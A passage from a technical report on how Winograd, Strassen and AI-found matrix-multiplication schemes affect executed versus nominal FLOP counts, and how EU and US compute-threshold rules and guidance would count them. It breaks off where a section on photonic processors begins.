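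The library can also pick the best algorithm for each convolution automatically, a feature called autotuning that NVIDIA recommends. The programming framework TensorFlow autotunes by default, while PyTorch needs one extra line of code. Two developers could therefore train the same network on different chips and unintentionally execute different numbers of operations.

On GPUs, Winograd's main competitor is now specialised hardware for ordinary matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's tensor cores multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. When they first appeared, in the V100, NVIDIA said that cuDNN could use them only with its matrix-multiplication routine, so choosing Winograd meant giving them up. That restriction no longer applies, and the program by Zhang and colleagues runs on tensor cores with 16-bit numbers. *Enabling Memory-efficient Im2win Convolution with Multi-precision Support*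 (2026) describes an alternative to Winograd that rearranges the image in memory instead of reducing the number of multiplications. Across 12 test layers, it ran 1.4 times faster than the routines cuDNN selected for tensor cores.

Winograd can save more multiplications on three-dimensional data, such as medical scans and video. Applying F(2,3) along three dimensions cuts multiplications by a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.25 along two. In *AirWino*, Gui and colleagues ran UNet-3D, a network for medical images, on a 48-core ARM server chip in 6.8 seconds, compared with 84 for the faster of two existing alternatives. Even F(6×6×6,3×3×3) saves too few multiplications to explain that twelvefold gain, so part of it must come from better programming. On the two-dimensional VGG-16, their code took 477 milliseconds, compared with 898 for ARM's own library, which already used Winograd. Both tests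 measured inference only.

### A realistic range

For most convolutional image networks, Winograd-style algorithms plausibly cut the operations executed in training by a factor of 1 to 1.7. Reaching 1.7 requires a suitable network design and fast routines for all three passes. A network made entirely of wide three-by-three layers could reach a factor of about 3 with the two tile sizes that cuDNN used most often in *perf4sight*. Running time probably falls by a factor of 1 to 1.8, or about 2 in favourable cases, but the whole-network timings behind this estimate cover only the forward pass. A convolutional model with a nominal count of 10^25 FLOP would typically execute between 6 × 10^24 and 10^25, or about 3 × 10^24 in the extreme case.

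## Whether the saving reaches language models

Minimal filtering barely affects the transformers that make up most models above 10^25 FLOP, because they spend nearly all their arithmetic on matrix multiplication. Other algorithms can reduce the number of operations in matrix multiplication, but by less, and there is no public evidence that anyone has trained a large language model with them.

### Where a transformer's operations go

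A transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer first computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get attention scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, which the layer uses to average the values. The layer ends with an output projection and a feed-forward network, both large matrix multiplications.

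*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives standard formulas for the attention steps. The table applies them to a layer with the width of GPT-3 (12,288 numbers per token and 96 attention heads), a text of 8,192 tokens and the usual feed-forward network:

| Step | Million FLOP per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 906 | 22.5% |
| Attention scores | 201 | 5.0% |
| Softmax | 2 | 0.06% |
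| Averaging the values | 201 | 5.0% |
| Output projection | 302 | 7.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 2,416 | 60.0% |

Every row except softmax is matrix multiplication. Smaller steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, would add well under 1%. For GPT-2 at the same text length, *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) attributes 99.43% of FLOP to matrix multiplication and 0.56% to softmax. Softmax still takes 22% of the running time on an NVIDIA H100. In the image classifier ResNet50, by contrast, convolution accounts for 99% of the FLOP, according to *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023).

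Minimal filtering saves no multiplications in a transformer's weight matrices, because they act on one token at a time, as a one-by-one filter acts on one pixel.

### Models that still use convolution

Convolution matters most in older image generators, which are diffusion models that start from random noise and remove it in steps. Stable Diffusion removes the noise with a U-Net, a network that mixes convolution and attention. *SD-Acc* (2025) reports that the U-Net, which runs at every step, takes nearly 100 times as long as the decoder that produces the final image. Many newer generators use a transformer instead, and *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) cites evidence that state-of-the-art results do not depend on the U-Net's convolutional structure.

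Video models have moved the same way. In the text-to-video models analysed in *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025), a transformer runs at every step, while the decoder's convolutions run once per video. When developers train such transformers on long videos, attention becomes one of the largest uses of compute, as *VSA* (2025) notes, and attention is also matrix multiplication. The video model in *Back to Pixels* (2026) still uses convolutions, however, to add detail to full-resolution frames. At 960 by 1,664 pixels, it needs about as many FLOP as a comparable model without that component but takes 9% longer, because convolutions use the GPU less efficiently than matrix multiplications do.

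Speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper put a few small convolution layers in front of a transformer. Some experimental language models also include convolutions, but *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) rewrites the convolutions as matrix multiplications so that tensor cores can process them.

### Winograd's 1968 identity

Winograd also published a method for matrix multiplication, in 1968. It is unrelated to minimal filtering, as Pogue and Nicolici (2023), in *Fast Inner-Product Algorithms and Architectures for Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, point out. For a row (a1, a2) and a column (b1, b2), it uses this identity:

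```
a1·b1 + a2·b2 = (a1 + b2)·(a2 + b1) − a1·a2 − b1·b2
```

In the matrix example from the first section, multiplying the row (1, 2) by the column (5, 7) gave 19. The identity gives (1 + 7) × (2 + 5) − 1 × 2 − 5 × 7 = 56 − 2 − 35, which is also 19.

The right-hand side has three multiplications and the left only two. But a1·a2 depends only on the row, so the computer calculates it once and reuses it for every column. Likewise, it calculates b1·b2 once per column. Only the first product is new for each output, and longer rows work the same way, two entries at a time. In a large matrix the number of multiplications falls by almost half. Pogue and Nicolici's formulas give these totals for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices:

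| | Textbook method | 1968 identity |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 68.7 billion | 34.4 billion |
| Additions and subtractions | 68.7 billion | 103.1 billion |
| Total FLOP | 137.42 billion | 137.46 billion |

A developer who used the identity throughout a training run would halve the multiplications but raise the total executed FLOP count very slightly.

The identity saves chip area by replacing some multipliers with adders. For fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, a multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits, while an adder's grows only in proportion to it. Pogue and Nicolici built what they describe as the first machine-learning accelerator based on the identity. The identity's original form slowed the clock because signals had to pass through two adders and a multiplier in one step. They restored the speed by rearranging the calculation so that each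 unit passes its sums on to the next. The largest grid they could fit on their test device did the work of 80 by 80 ordinary units, compared with 56 by 56 for the conventional design.

The accelerator handles 8- to 16-bit fixed-point numbers. Large training runs use floating-point numbers, for which adders require more hardware relative to multipliers. The identity also adds inputs to weights, and if one is much larger than the other, the smaller one loses digits to rounding.

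### Seven products instead of eight

Fast matrix multiplication in the usual sense began in 1969, when the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight:

```
m1 = (a11 + a22)·(b11 + b22)       c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
m2 = (a21 + a22)·b11               c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11·(b12 − b22)               c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22·(b21 − b11)               c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
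m5 = (a11 + a12)·b22
m6 = (a21 − a11)·(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 − a22)·(b21 + b22)
```

For the matrices in the first section, the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top-left output is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, and the other three are 22, 43 and 50, as before.

For single numbers this isn't worthwhile, since saving one multiplication takes 14 more additions. But the formulas always keep the factor from the first matrix on the left, so each letter can also stand for a block, a quarter of a large matrix. Each m is then a product of two blocks. Doubling a block's side length makes multiplication eight times as much work but addition only four times as much, so for large matrices the extra additions hardly matter.

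The computer can also apply the same trick to each of the seven smaller products. Every such level of recursion leaves seven eighths of the multiplications:

| Levels | Block products | Reduction in multiplications | Reduction in total FLOP, 4,096 by 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 instead of 8 | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 49 instead of 64 | 23.4% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 343 instead of 512 | 33.0% | 32.7% |

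Strassen's method lowers the executed FLOP count, unlike Winograd's 1968 identity. With one or two levels of recursion, the difference from the nominal count would stay within the 30% error margin that the EU guidelines allow for compute estimates.

### Records found by AI

Finding a scheme with fewer products is a search problem, and AI systems have become good at it. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treats the search as a game, multiplied 4 by 4 matrices with 47 products instead of the 49 that Strassen's method needs. But its scheme works only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so it is useless for neural networks. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models write and revise programs, found a scheme with 48 products for complex numbers. Complex multiplications take more computation than ordinary ones, so this scheme didn't reduce the work for the real numbers in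 a neural network either. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon presented a 48-product scheme that doesn't need complex numbers.

That version still needed 315 additions and scalings. In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues cut them to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*. Applied once to 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, their 48-product scheme takes about 103.3 billion FLOP. The best form of Strassen's method with 49 products, which needs only 156 other operations, takes 105.4 billion, so the record scheme saves about 2%.

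The best known scheme for multiplying 3 by 3 matrices still uses 23 products, compared with 27 in the textbook method. In July 2026 a researcher used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search for a scheme with 22. The search led instead to a scheme with 23 products and only 55 additions, which *55 Additions Suffice for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication at Rank 23* (2026) describes. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites work that had reduced the number of additions to 52 by November.

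Progress has been broader for other matrix shapes. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reduces the number of multiplications needed for 207 matrix formats. It also notes that AI-found schemes often contain large integers, fractions or complex numbers, which create extra work for hardware.

### Exponents and usable algorithms

The largest advances of 2026 concern the exponent, which measures how fast the work grows as matrices become very large. The textbook method has an exponent of 3, so doubling the matrix size multiplies the work by 8. Strassen's method has an exponent of about 2.807, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 7. In October 2026, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) listed 17 earlier improvements since 1969 and added another, lowering the bound on the exponent to 2.37116. The same month, OpenAI released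 three preprints that lowered the bound to 2.25.

| Method | Exponent | Factor when the size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 8 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.19 |
| Zadeh, October 2026 | 2.37116 | 5.17 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 |

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains why the latest improvement is so large. For more than three decades, every improvement had refined the same approach to the same family of algebraic objects, and a broad version of that approach cannot bring the exponent below 2.3078. OpenAI's proof used a new technique to combine products that earlier methods had to keep separate.

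The exponent in OpenAI's result leaves out the constant factor, so it does not determine the number of operations by itself. If it did, a 4,096 by 4,096 multiplication would take 512 times fewer operations, and compute thresholds would become meaningless. OpenAI's proof also did not construct an algorithm, but Pass (2026) has since constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

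The construction extends the idea behind Toom-Cook, in which a few well-chosen products determine many coefficients. It computes c + 2 polynomial products, one of them only in part, with c polynomial multiplications. Repeating this in many variables eventually yields a block scheme like Strassen's. The exponent depends on c:

```
exponent just above  3/2 · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)
```

The formula gives 3 for c = 2, the same as the textbook method, and about 2.37 for c = 10. It approaches 2.25 as c grows. Increasing c requires many more variables and a larger block scheme. The algorithm's constants are so large that Pass calls it "galactic", and no one will train a model with it.

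Practical methods have exponents close to Strassen's. In *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026) reached an exponent of 2.8016 with a 6 by 6 scheme whose constant they describe as reasonable.

### Gains on current chips

Even Strassen's method saves time only on large matrices. It needs fewer operations than the textbook method once matrices reach a size of about 16, according to *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025). *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (2018) lowered the size at which it breaks even in time on GPUs to 1,536, from about 7,168 in earlier programs.

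Memory traffic offsets some of the saving. One level of Strassen's algorithm turns the four blocks of each input matrix into seven combinations, which take up 1.75 times as much space, and the chip has to write them to memory and read them back. The extra additions also reduce the saving, because they run on slower general-purpose circuits while tensor cores speed up only the seven products.

*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from Tencent, is the most thorough recent test. For each matrix shape, the program can choose among Strassen's method, several AlphaTensor schemes and the standard method. Across 960 shapes from large models, it was 7.5% faster than NVIDIA's library on an H20 GPU with 16-bit numbers and 11.8% faster on an A100 with 32-bit numbers. When whole models processed a prompt, the average gain was 11.5% to 18.1%. The reported speeds are based on the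 nominal count, as Lavin and Gray's are.

Those chips and number formats favour the method. Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for when the saved arithmetic outweighs the extra memory traffic. For square matrices and one level of Strassen, the matrix dimension must exceed 26 times the number of FLOP the chip can perform in the time it takes to move one number. An H20 can perform about 74, so Strassen saves time on matrices larger than roughly 1,900 by 1,900. An H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast and has slightly slower memory, so it can perform about 590, and the matrices must be larger than about 15,000 by 15,000. Developers also split their weight matrices across many chips, which makes each piece smaller. The gains on the H20 may therefore be weak evidence of gains on the chips that most large training runs use.

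Purpose-built hardware could change this. The designs in *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* build the seven-product scheme into the circuitry. This saves multipliers instead of time and comes closer to the theoretical reduction. A developer who trained on such chips would execute fewer operations, even without setting out to reduce them.

### Rounding errors that mix tokens

Developers increasingly train with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which have little precision to spare. Strassen's method adds matrix blocks before multiplying them, and rounding those sums introduces extra error. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate that each level of recursion in Strassen's original version doubles the typical error relative to the standard method. They also prove that, under their error model, no seven-product scheme for 2 by 2 matrices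 can bring that factor below 5/3.

Strassen's algorithm can severely reduce a real model's accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tested two levels of Strassen in FP8 in almost every linear layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter language model. The model's accuracy on 240 science questions fell from 34.6% to 18.8%. Two repaired versions scored 35.4% and 32.9%, about the same as the original.

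But the repaired versions had a subtler fault: later tokens could affect the results for earlier ones, which a language model should compute without using anything that follows. Each row of the input matrix represents a token, so adding blocks of rows adds different tokens together. In exact arithmetic the unwanted parts cancel out, but rounding leaves traces of them. When Xie and colleagues replaced only the text that the model should not have been able to use, answers changed on 5.8% and 10.0% of the questions with the repaired versions, on 4.2% to 7.5% with Zhu and colleagues' program, and on none with the standard FP8 routine.

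This could be more serious in training, although neither team tested that. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and a trace of the next token would reveal part of the answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* solves this problem for inference by first rounding each token to small whole numbers, so that the additions and subtractions are exact and the later tokens cancel completely. With one level of Strassen, this raised the throughput of SGLang, a program for running language models, by 1.2% to 5.6% over its FP8 mode. The gain is well short of the 12.5% reduction in multiplications, partly because matrix multiplication is only part of the running time.

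### Evidence from large training runs

No public evidence shows that any developer has trained a large language model with Strassen's method, an AI-found scheme or the 1968 identity. Zhu and colleagues would have good reason to cite such a case, but they note these methods' "absence in production-level Deep Learning". The only training application they mention is StraGCN, a 2025 program for graph neural networks, which are far smaller than frontier models.

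Developers who document their training in detail describe ordinary matrix-multiplication routines. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, reports using NVIDIA's FP8 matrix multiplication on H100 chips at about 60% utilisation. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) reports that instability in large runs has limited the use of FP8. Since even the standard method is difficult to run at that precision, there is little room for an algorithm that adds more error.

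The leading companies do not publish their matrix routines, so secret use of fast algorithms is possible, but it would have a limited effect on the count. A language model with a nominal count of 10^25 FLOP would execute about 8.8 × 10^24 if the developer used one level of Strassen for every matrix multiplication, and about 7.7 × 10^24 with two levels. In practice, some layers would keep the standard method. Even for inference on an H20, Zhu and colleagues' program chose a fast scheme for only 58% of the linear layers in DeepSeek-R1. For today's language models, the best estimate is that the executed FLOP count for matrix multiplication equals the nominal count.

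## How laws and official guidance count operations

None of the laws with a compute threshold distinguishes between nominal and executed operations. They refer to computation "used" in training, and their drafters apparently did not consider fast algorithms. The official guidance is more detailed. Most of its methods produce a nominal count, but it gives developers enough freedom to produce an executed count instead.

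### The statutory wording

The EU wording in the table comes from the European Commission's pages on Article 3, Article 51 and Recital 111. (A recital explains the aims of an EU law.) The California wording comes from AGORA's copy of SB 53, and the New York wording from the amended act published by the New York State Senate. The Illinois definition appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law kept it.

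| Law | Operations covered | Wording on use | Stages included |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Floating-point operations, including assignments | "computation used for its training" | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar methods |
| California, SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations | "trained using a quantity of computing power" | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
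| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California |

Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value, as in x = 3.5. Engineers do not normally count assignments as FLOP, and counting one for the result of every multiplication and addition would roughly double the total. Many chips carry out a multiply-accumulate as a single instruction, and counting it as one "mathematical operation" would halve the total. The Commission's formulas count a multiply-accumulate as two operations and an assignment as none. Since the definition itself could be read to double or halve the count, it can hardly settle which algorithm to assume.

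The EU definition also covers only floating-point numbers, so on a literal reading a model trained entirely with integers would use no FLOP. The three American laws avoid this gap by including integer operations, but their wording is too broad because it also covers the integer arithmetic that programs use to track where data sits in memory, which standard estimates of training compute leave out.

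An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, used even broader wording. It counted "computational operations", with integer and floating-point operations only as examples, and also required a compute cost above $100 million. The governor signed the amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Arguments for each reading

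The literal wording of all four laws favours an executed count, because a developer who trains with a fast algorithm does not "use" the operations that the algorithm avoids. However, the California and New York laws also cover a developer who "intends to use" enough computing power. Before training, that developer can know the network's design and the amount of data, but perhaps not which routines the software library will select, so an early estimate will usually be nominal.

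The purpose of the thresholds also favours a nominal count. Recital 111 describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A fast algorithm does not change those capabilities, so a good approximation of them should stay the same when one is used.

Article 51(3) is weak evidence for the executed reading. It requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". One could infer that a faster algorithm is supposed to lower a model's count, and that the Commission should respond by lowering the threshold. However, "algorithmic improvements" in AI usually means better training methods, which reach the same capability with fewer operations, whichever way they are counted.

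The word "cumulative" in Article 51(2) concerns which stages of training to add together, so it doesn't resolve whether to count nominal or executed operations. The American laws likewise require a developer who modifies an existing model to include the original training run in the total. If the original developer counted differently, that total would mix nominal and executed operations.

California could use a yearly review to clarify its definition of "frontier model". By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. SB 53 requires the department to aim for one that is simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A nominal count suits the first two aims because it requires only the network's design and the amount of data. An estimate from chip time may suit the third better, because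 outsiders can check chip time more easily than a confidential design.

### The Commission's scope rules

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to estimate training compute. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, they should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

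The broader scope includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the total includes the compute for all 100. Developers need not include compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, safety tests, or experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them. They can also leave out compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers, and "parent" models, which the new model learns to imitate.

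Developers have the most reason to use fast algorithms for inference, which includes generating data. A language model's executed count could therefore fall slightly below its nominal count even if the developer trained it with standard routines. If data generation accounted for a tenth of the total and one level of Strassen's method cut those operations by 12.4%, the total would fall by about 1.2%.

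### The Commission's two methods

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

```
C = N · L · H · U

C   training compute, in FLOP
N   number of chips
L   duration of use, in seconds
H   peak speed of one chip, in FLOP/s
U   average utilisation
```

One of the annex's examples is an unnamed language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on NVIDIA H100s. The European Commission multiplies that time by the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

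The architecture-based method starts from the network. The developer works out the number of operations in one forward and backward pass and multiplies it by the number of passes. For dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token, the annex gives a shortcut:

```
C ≈ 6 · P · D

P   number of parameters
D   number of training tokens
```

The factor of six comes from the multiply-accumulates described earlier. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiply-accumulate per token, which is two FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or four FLOP. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active ones.

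The shortcut in the annex's architecture-based method uses only the numbers of parameters and tokens, so it gives the same result whether the chips ran the textbook matrix multiplication algorithm or Strassen's. The annex nonetheless describes the method as estimating "the number of operations performed", which sounds like a count of the operations the chips executed.

The shortcut also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the shortcut's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Most of that model's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and the error would be larger with longer texts. In the GPT-3-sized layer from the previous section, computing attention scores and averaging would add 11% to the operations in the other matrix multiplications at 8,192 tokens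 and 178% at 131,072 tokens.

A footnote in the annex is supposed to exclude such cases. It allows the shortcut if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Every large language model meets that condition, because it has billions of parameters and a context of at most millions of tokens. The Commission presumably meant the width of the network's layers, which does determine attention's share of the computation.

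### Equal operations and recomputation

Developers may estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. They must count operations equally at every floating-point precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one.

Precision still affects the hardware-based method because a chip's peak speed depends on it. According to Erben and colleagues, halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers but entered the chip's 16-bit peak speed could report half the correct total.

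The best evidence that the Commission intends a nominal count is its exclusion of recomputed activations. If a developer discards and recalculates every intermediate result, the chips run the forward pass twice and execute about eight operations per parameter per token, but the annex lets the developer report six.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, also excludes recomputation, because the extra operations save memory but do not make the model more capable. By the same logic, the count should not fall when a fast algorithm avoids operations, because the model does not become less capable. Neither the Commission nor the Forum draws this conclusion. The annex lists recomputation among the things that "need not be included", which permits a nominal count but does not require one.

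### The study for the Joint Research Centre

Erben and colleagues give more detailed advice. They recommend counting matrix multiplications and ignoring smaller steps such as normalisation, which rescales numbers between layers. In the body of the study they prefer the hardware-based method, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals little about the model. In their proposed guidance, however, they recommend using both methods and taking the harmonic mean of the results:

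```
harmonic mean of a and b  =  2ab / (a + b)
```

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower estimate than an ordinary average is. For estimates of 1 and 3, it is 1.5 instead of 2. The choice of average can matter because the two methods often give different estimates, even without fast algorithms. Among 23 models with enough published information, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4.

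Erben and colleagues define utilisation as model FLOP utilisation, which compares the number of tokens processed per second with the maximum the chips could process, given the model's architecture. This is a nominal measure. If a developer calculates it from the same run using the shortcut, the hardware-based method becomes circular:

```
U = 6·P·D / (N·L·H)     so     N·L·H·U = 6·P·D
```

The two methods then agree automatically, so neither can be used to check the other. For an independent check, the developer would need to obtain the utilisation another way, for example from earlier test runs.

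The study is not entirely consistent here, because it also states that the hardware-based method includes normalisation and other small steps by default. That is true only if utilisation covers everything the chip executed.

Erben and colleagues more clearly favour an executed count for BitNet, a type of language model with one-bit weights. They recommend counting the "actual operations performed" instead of their full-precision equivalents. A one-bit weight can represent only +1 or −1, so each multiplication becomes a change of sign, followed by the usual addition. If applied consistently, their recommendation would also let developers claim the savings from Winograd's and Strassen's algorithms.

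The study's calculation for BitNet compares energy use instead of counting operations. An ordinary multiply-accumulate uses 7.66 picojoules and BitNet's version uses 0.20, a ratio of about 38, so the study divides the factor of six in the shortcut by 38 and gets 0.16. Removing the multiplications but keeping the additions would cut the number of operations by only about half. The energy conversion also conflicts with the study's recommendation to count all operations equally at every precision.

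The case for counting the operations actually executed is stronger for BitNet than for Winograd's method. BitNet's one-bit weights make a different model, which may have different capabilities, whereas Winograd's method leaves the weights the same apart from rounding. A rule could therefore recognize BitNet's reduction in operations and still ignore Winograd's.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

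The Forum generally prefers a formula based on the architecture, which it considers more precise, but accepts a hardware-based estimate, particularly for a first check. For the hardware estimate, it multiplies chip time by peak speed and does not mention utilisation. Taken literally, this gives the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed, which is an upper limit on the number they actually performed.

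The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, a much stricter limit than the Commission's 30%. If the correct figure were the executed count, a developer who used one level of Strassen throughout could not report the nominal count instead, because the two counts differ by 12.4%. The nominal count would be acceptable only if Strassen covered no more than about 40% of the arithmetic.

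### A Winograd saving in an image model

One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed diffusion model that generates images, has one billion parameters and took 200,000 chip-hours to train on NVIDIA A100s. The annex assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, and rounds the result to 10^23 FLOP. The unrounded figure is slightly above the threshold for general-purpose models.

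Suppose that the developer used the textbook method in that run, and that three-by-three convolutions accounted for 80% of the operations. Both are assumptions, since the annex does not describe the network. If F(2×2,3×3) then cut the convolution work by a factor of 2.25 in all three training passes, the counts would be:

```
Nominal:    200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5      =  1.08 × 10^23 FLOP
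Executed:   1.08 × 10^23 × (0.8 / 2.25 + 0.2)        =  6.0 × 10^22 FLOP
```

The nominal count is 8% above the 10^23 threshold, but the executed count is below it. The executed count is lower by a factor of 1.8, slightly more than the likely maximum of 1.7 for most image networks. Even a much smaller reduction would take the model below the threshold.

Running time would probably fall by less than the arithmetic. Suppose the Winograd version ran 1.5 times as fast and took about 133,000 hours of chip time. At full speed, the chips could have performed 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The reported figure now depends on the method:

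| Method | Utilisation | Result (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, textbook operations | Not needed | 1.08 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Architecture, Winograd operations | Not needed | 6.0 × 10^22 | No |
| Hardware, nominal utilisation | 75% | 1.08 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Hardware, executed utilisation | 42% | 6.0 × 10^22 | No |
| Hardware, utilisation assumed as in the annex | 50% | 7.2 × 10^22 | No |
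| Hardware, share of time the chips were busy | 95% (illustrative) | 1.37 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Chip time multiplied by peak speed | Not used | 1.44 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean of the first and fourth rows | 42% | 7.7 × 10^22 | No |

The table omits the shortcut 6·P·D because it does not work for convolutions, which reuse each weight at many positions in the image. The developer has to count the operations layer by layer. Erben and colleagues suggest using a FLOP profiler, a program that can do this from the model's architecture. It would normally give the textbook figure in the first row.

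The four rows with "hardware" in their names use the same chips, running time and peak speed, and differ only in what utilisation means. The annex asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which could have any of these meanings. Common monitoring software uses "GPU utilisation" for the share of time in which a chip is running any program, regardless of how much arithmetic it performs.

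A developer who assumes 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its examples, gets neither the nominal nor the executed count. With utilisation fixed, a shorter run gives a lower estimate, so a faster program appears to use less compute even if it executes just as many operations. The assumption also matters without a fast algorithm. If the Commission had assumed 46% instead of 50%, its example would have come out just below 10^23 FLOP.

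Falling below the threshold would not necessarily change this model's legal status, because the 10^23 figure is only indicative. The guidelines also note that image generators usually have a narrower range of abilities than language models. A developer near the threshold may therefore be able to argue against classification based on either the model's training compute or its range of abilities.

### Strassen's method and the 30% margin

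At 10^25 FLOP, most models are transformers, for which Strassen's method is the relevant case. The table applies it to every matrix multiplication in a run with a nominal count of 10^25, using the reductions from the previous section. No developer is publicly known to train this way. The last row gives the image model for comparison:

| Run | Executed count (FLOP) | Gap, as a share of the nominal count | Gap, as a share of the executed count |
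|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, one level | 8.8 × 10^24 | 12.4% | 14.2% |
| Strassen, two levels | 7.7 × 10^24 | 23.3% | 30.4% |
| Strassen, three levels | 6.7 × 10^24 | 32.7% | 48.6% |
| Image model with Winograd | 6.0 × 10^22 | 44.4% | 80.0% |

The Commission defines its margin as a share of the reported estimate, so the difference between the nominal and executed counts can be expressed as two percentages, depending on which count the developer reports. With two levels of Strassen, the difference is less than 30% if the developer reports the nominal count and slightly more than 30% if it reports the executed count. With one level, the difference is within the margin whichever count the developer reports, and with three levels it is outside the margin in both cases.

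The last column also shows how far a run's nominal count could exceed a threshold while its executed count stayed below it. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the nominal count could reach 1.14 × 10^25 with one level of Strassen and 1.49 × 10^25 with three. The same percentages apply at the American threshold of 10^26.

The Commission allows a 30% margin of error because precise estimates are difficult, for example when training has not finished. The margin does not resolve whether a developer should report nominal or executed operations, even if the two counts differ by less than 30%. A developer who knew both counts exactly would still have to decide which one to report.

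The two differences can also add up. With one level of Strassen, a run with a nominal count of 10^25 has an executed count of about 8.8 × 10^24. A developer could underestimate that figure and report 6.7 × 10^24, a third below the nominal count, while staying within the 30% margin.

The European Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and estimation method. Those records would help a regulator detect a difference in counting convention only if they also showed which algorithms the chips ran, which the annex does not specifically call for.

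## How photonic processors compute and where their energy goes

Winograd's and Strassen's algorithms reduce the number of operations, while photonic processors aim to reduce the energy each operation takes. Light can multiply and add using almost no energy. But the inputs are read from electronic memory and the results are stored there, and in the complete systems with published power figures, electronics use nearly all the energy.

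### Multiplying by dimming

A simple photonic processor represents a number as the brightness of a beam of light. It multiplies by sending the beam through a device that transmits a chosen fraction of the light. It adds by shining several beams on one photodetector, which produces a current proportional to their total brightness.

In the matrix example from the first section, multiplying the row (1, 2) by the column (5, 7) gave 19. To do this with light, divide the column by 10 and the row by 2, so that every number lies between 0 and 1. The column sets the brightness of two beams, and the row sets how much of each beam gets through:

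```
Beam 1:      0.5 mW × 0.5  =  0.25 mW
Beam 2:      0.7 mW × 1.0  =  0.70 mW
Detector:                     0.95 mW
Rescaled:    0.95 × 20     =  19
```

Several devices can do the dimming:

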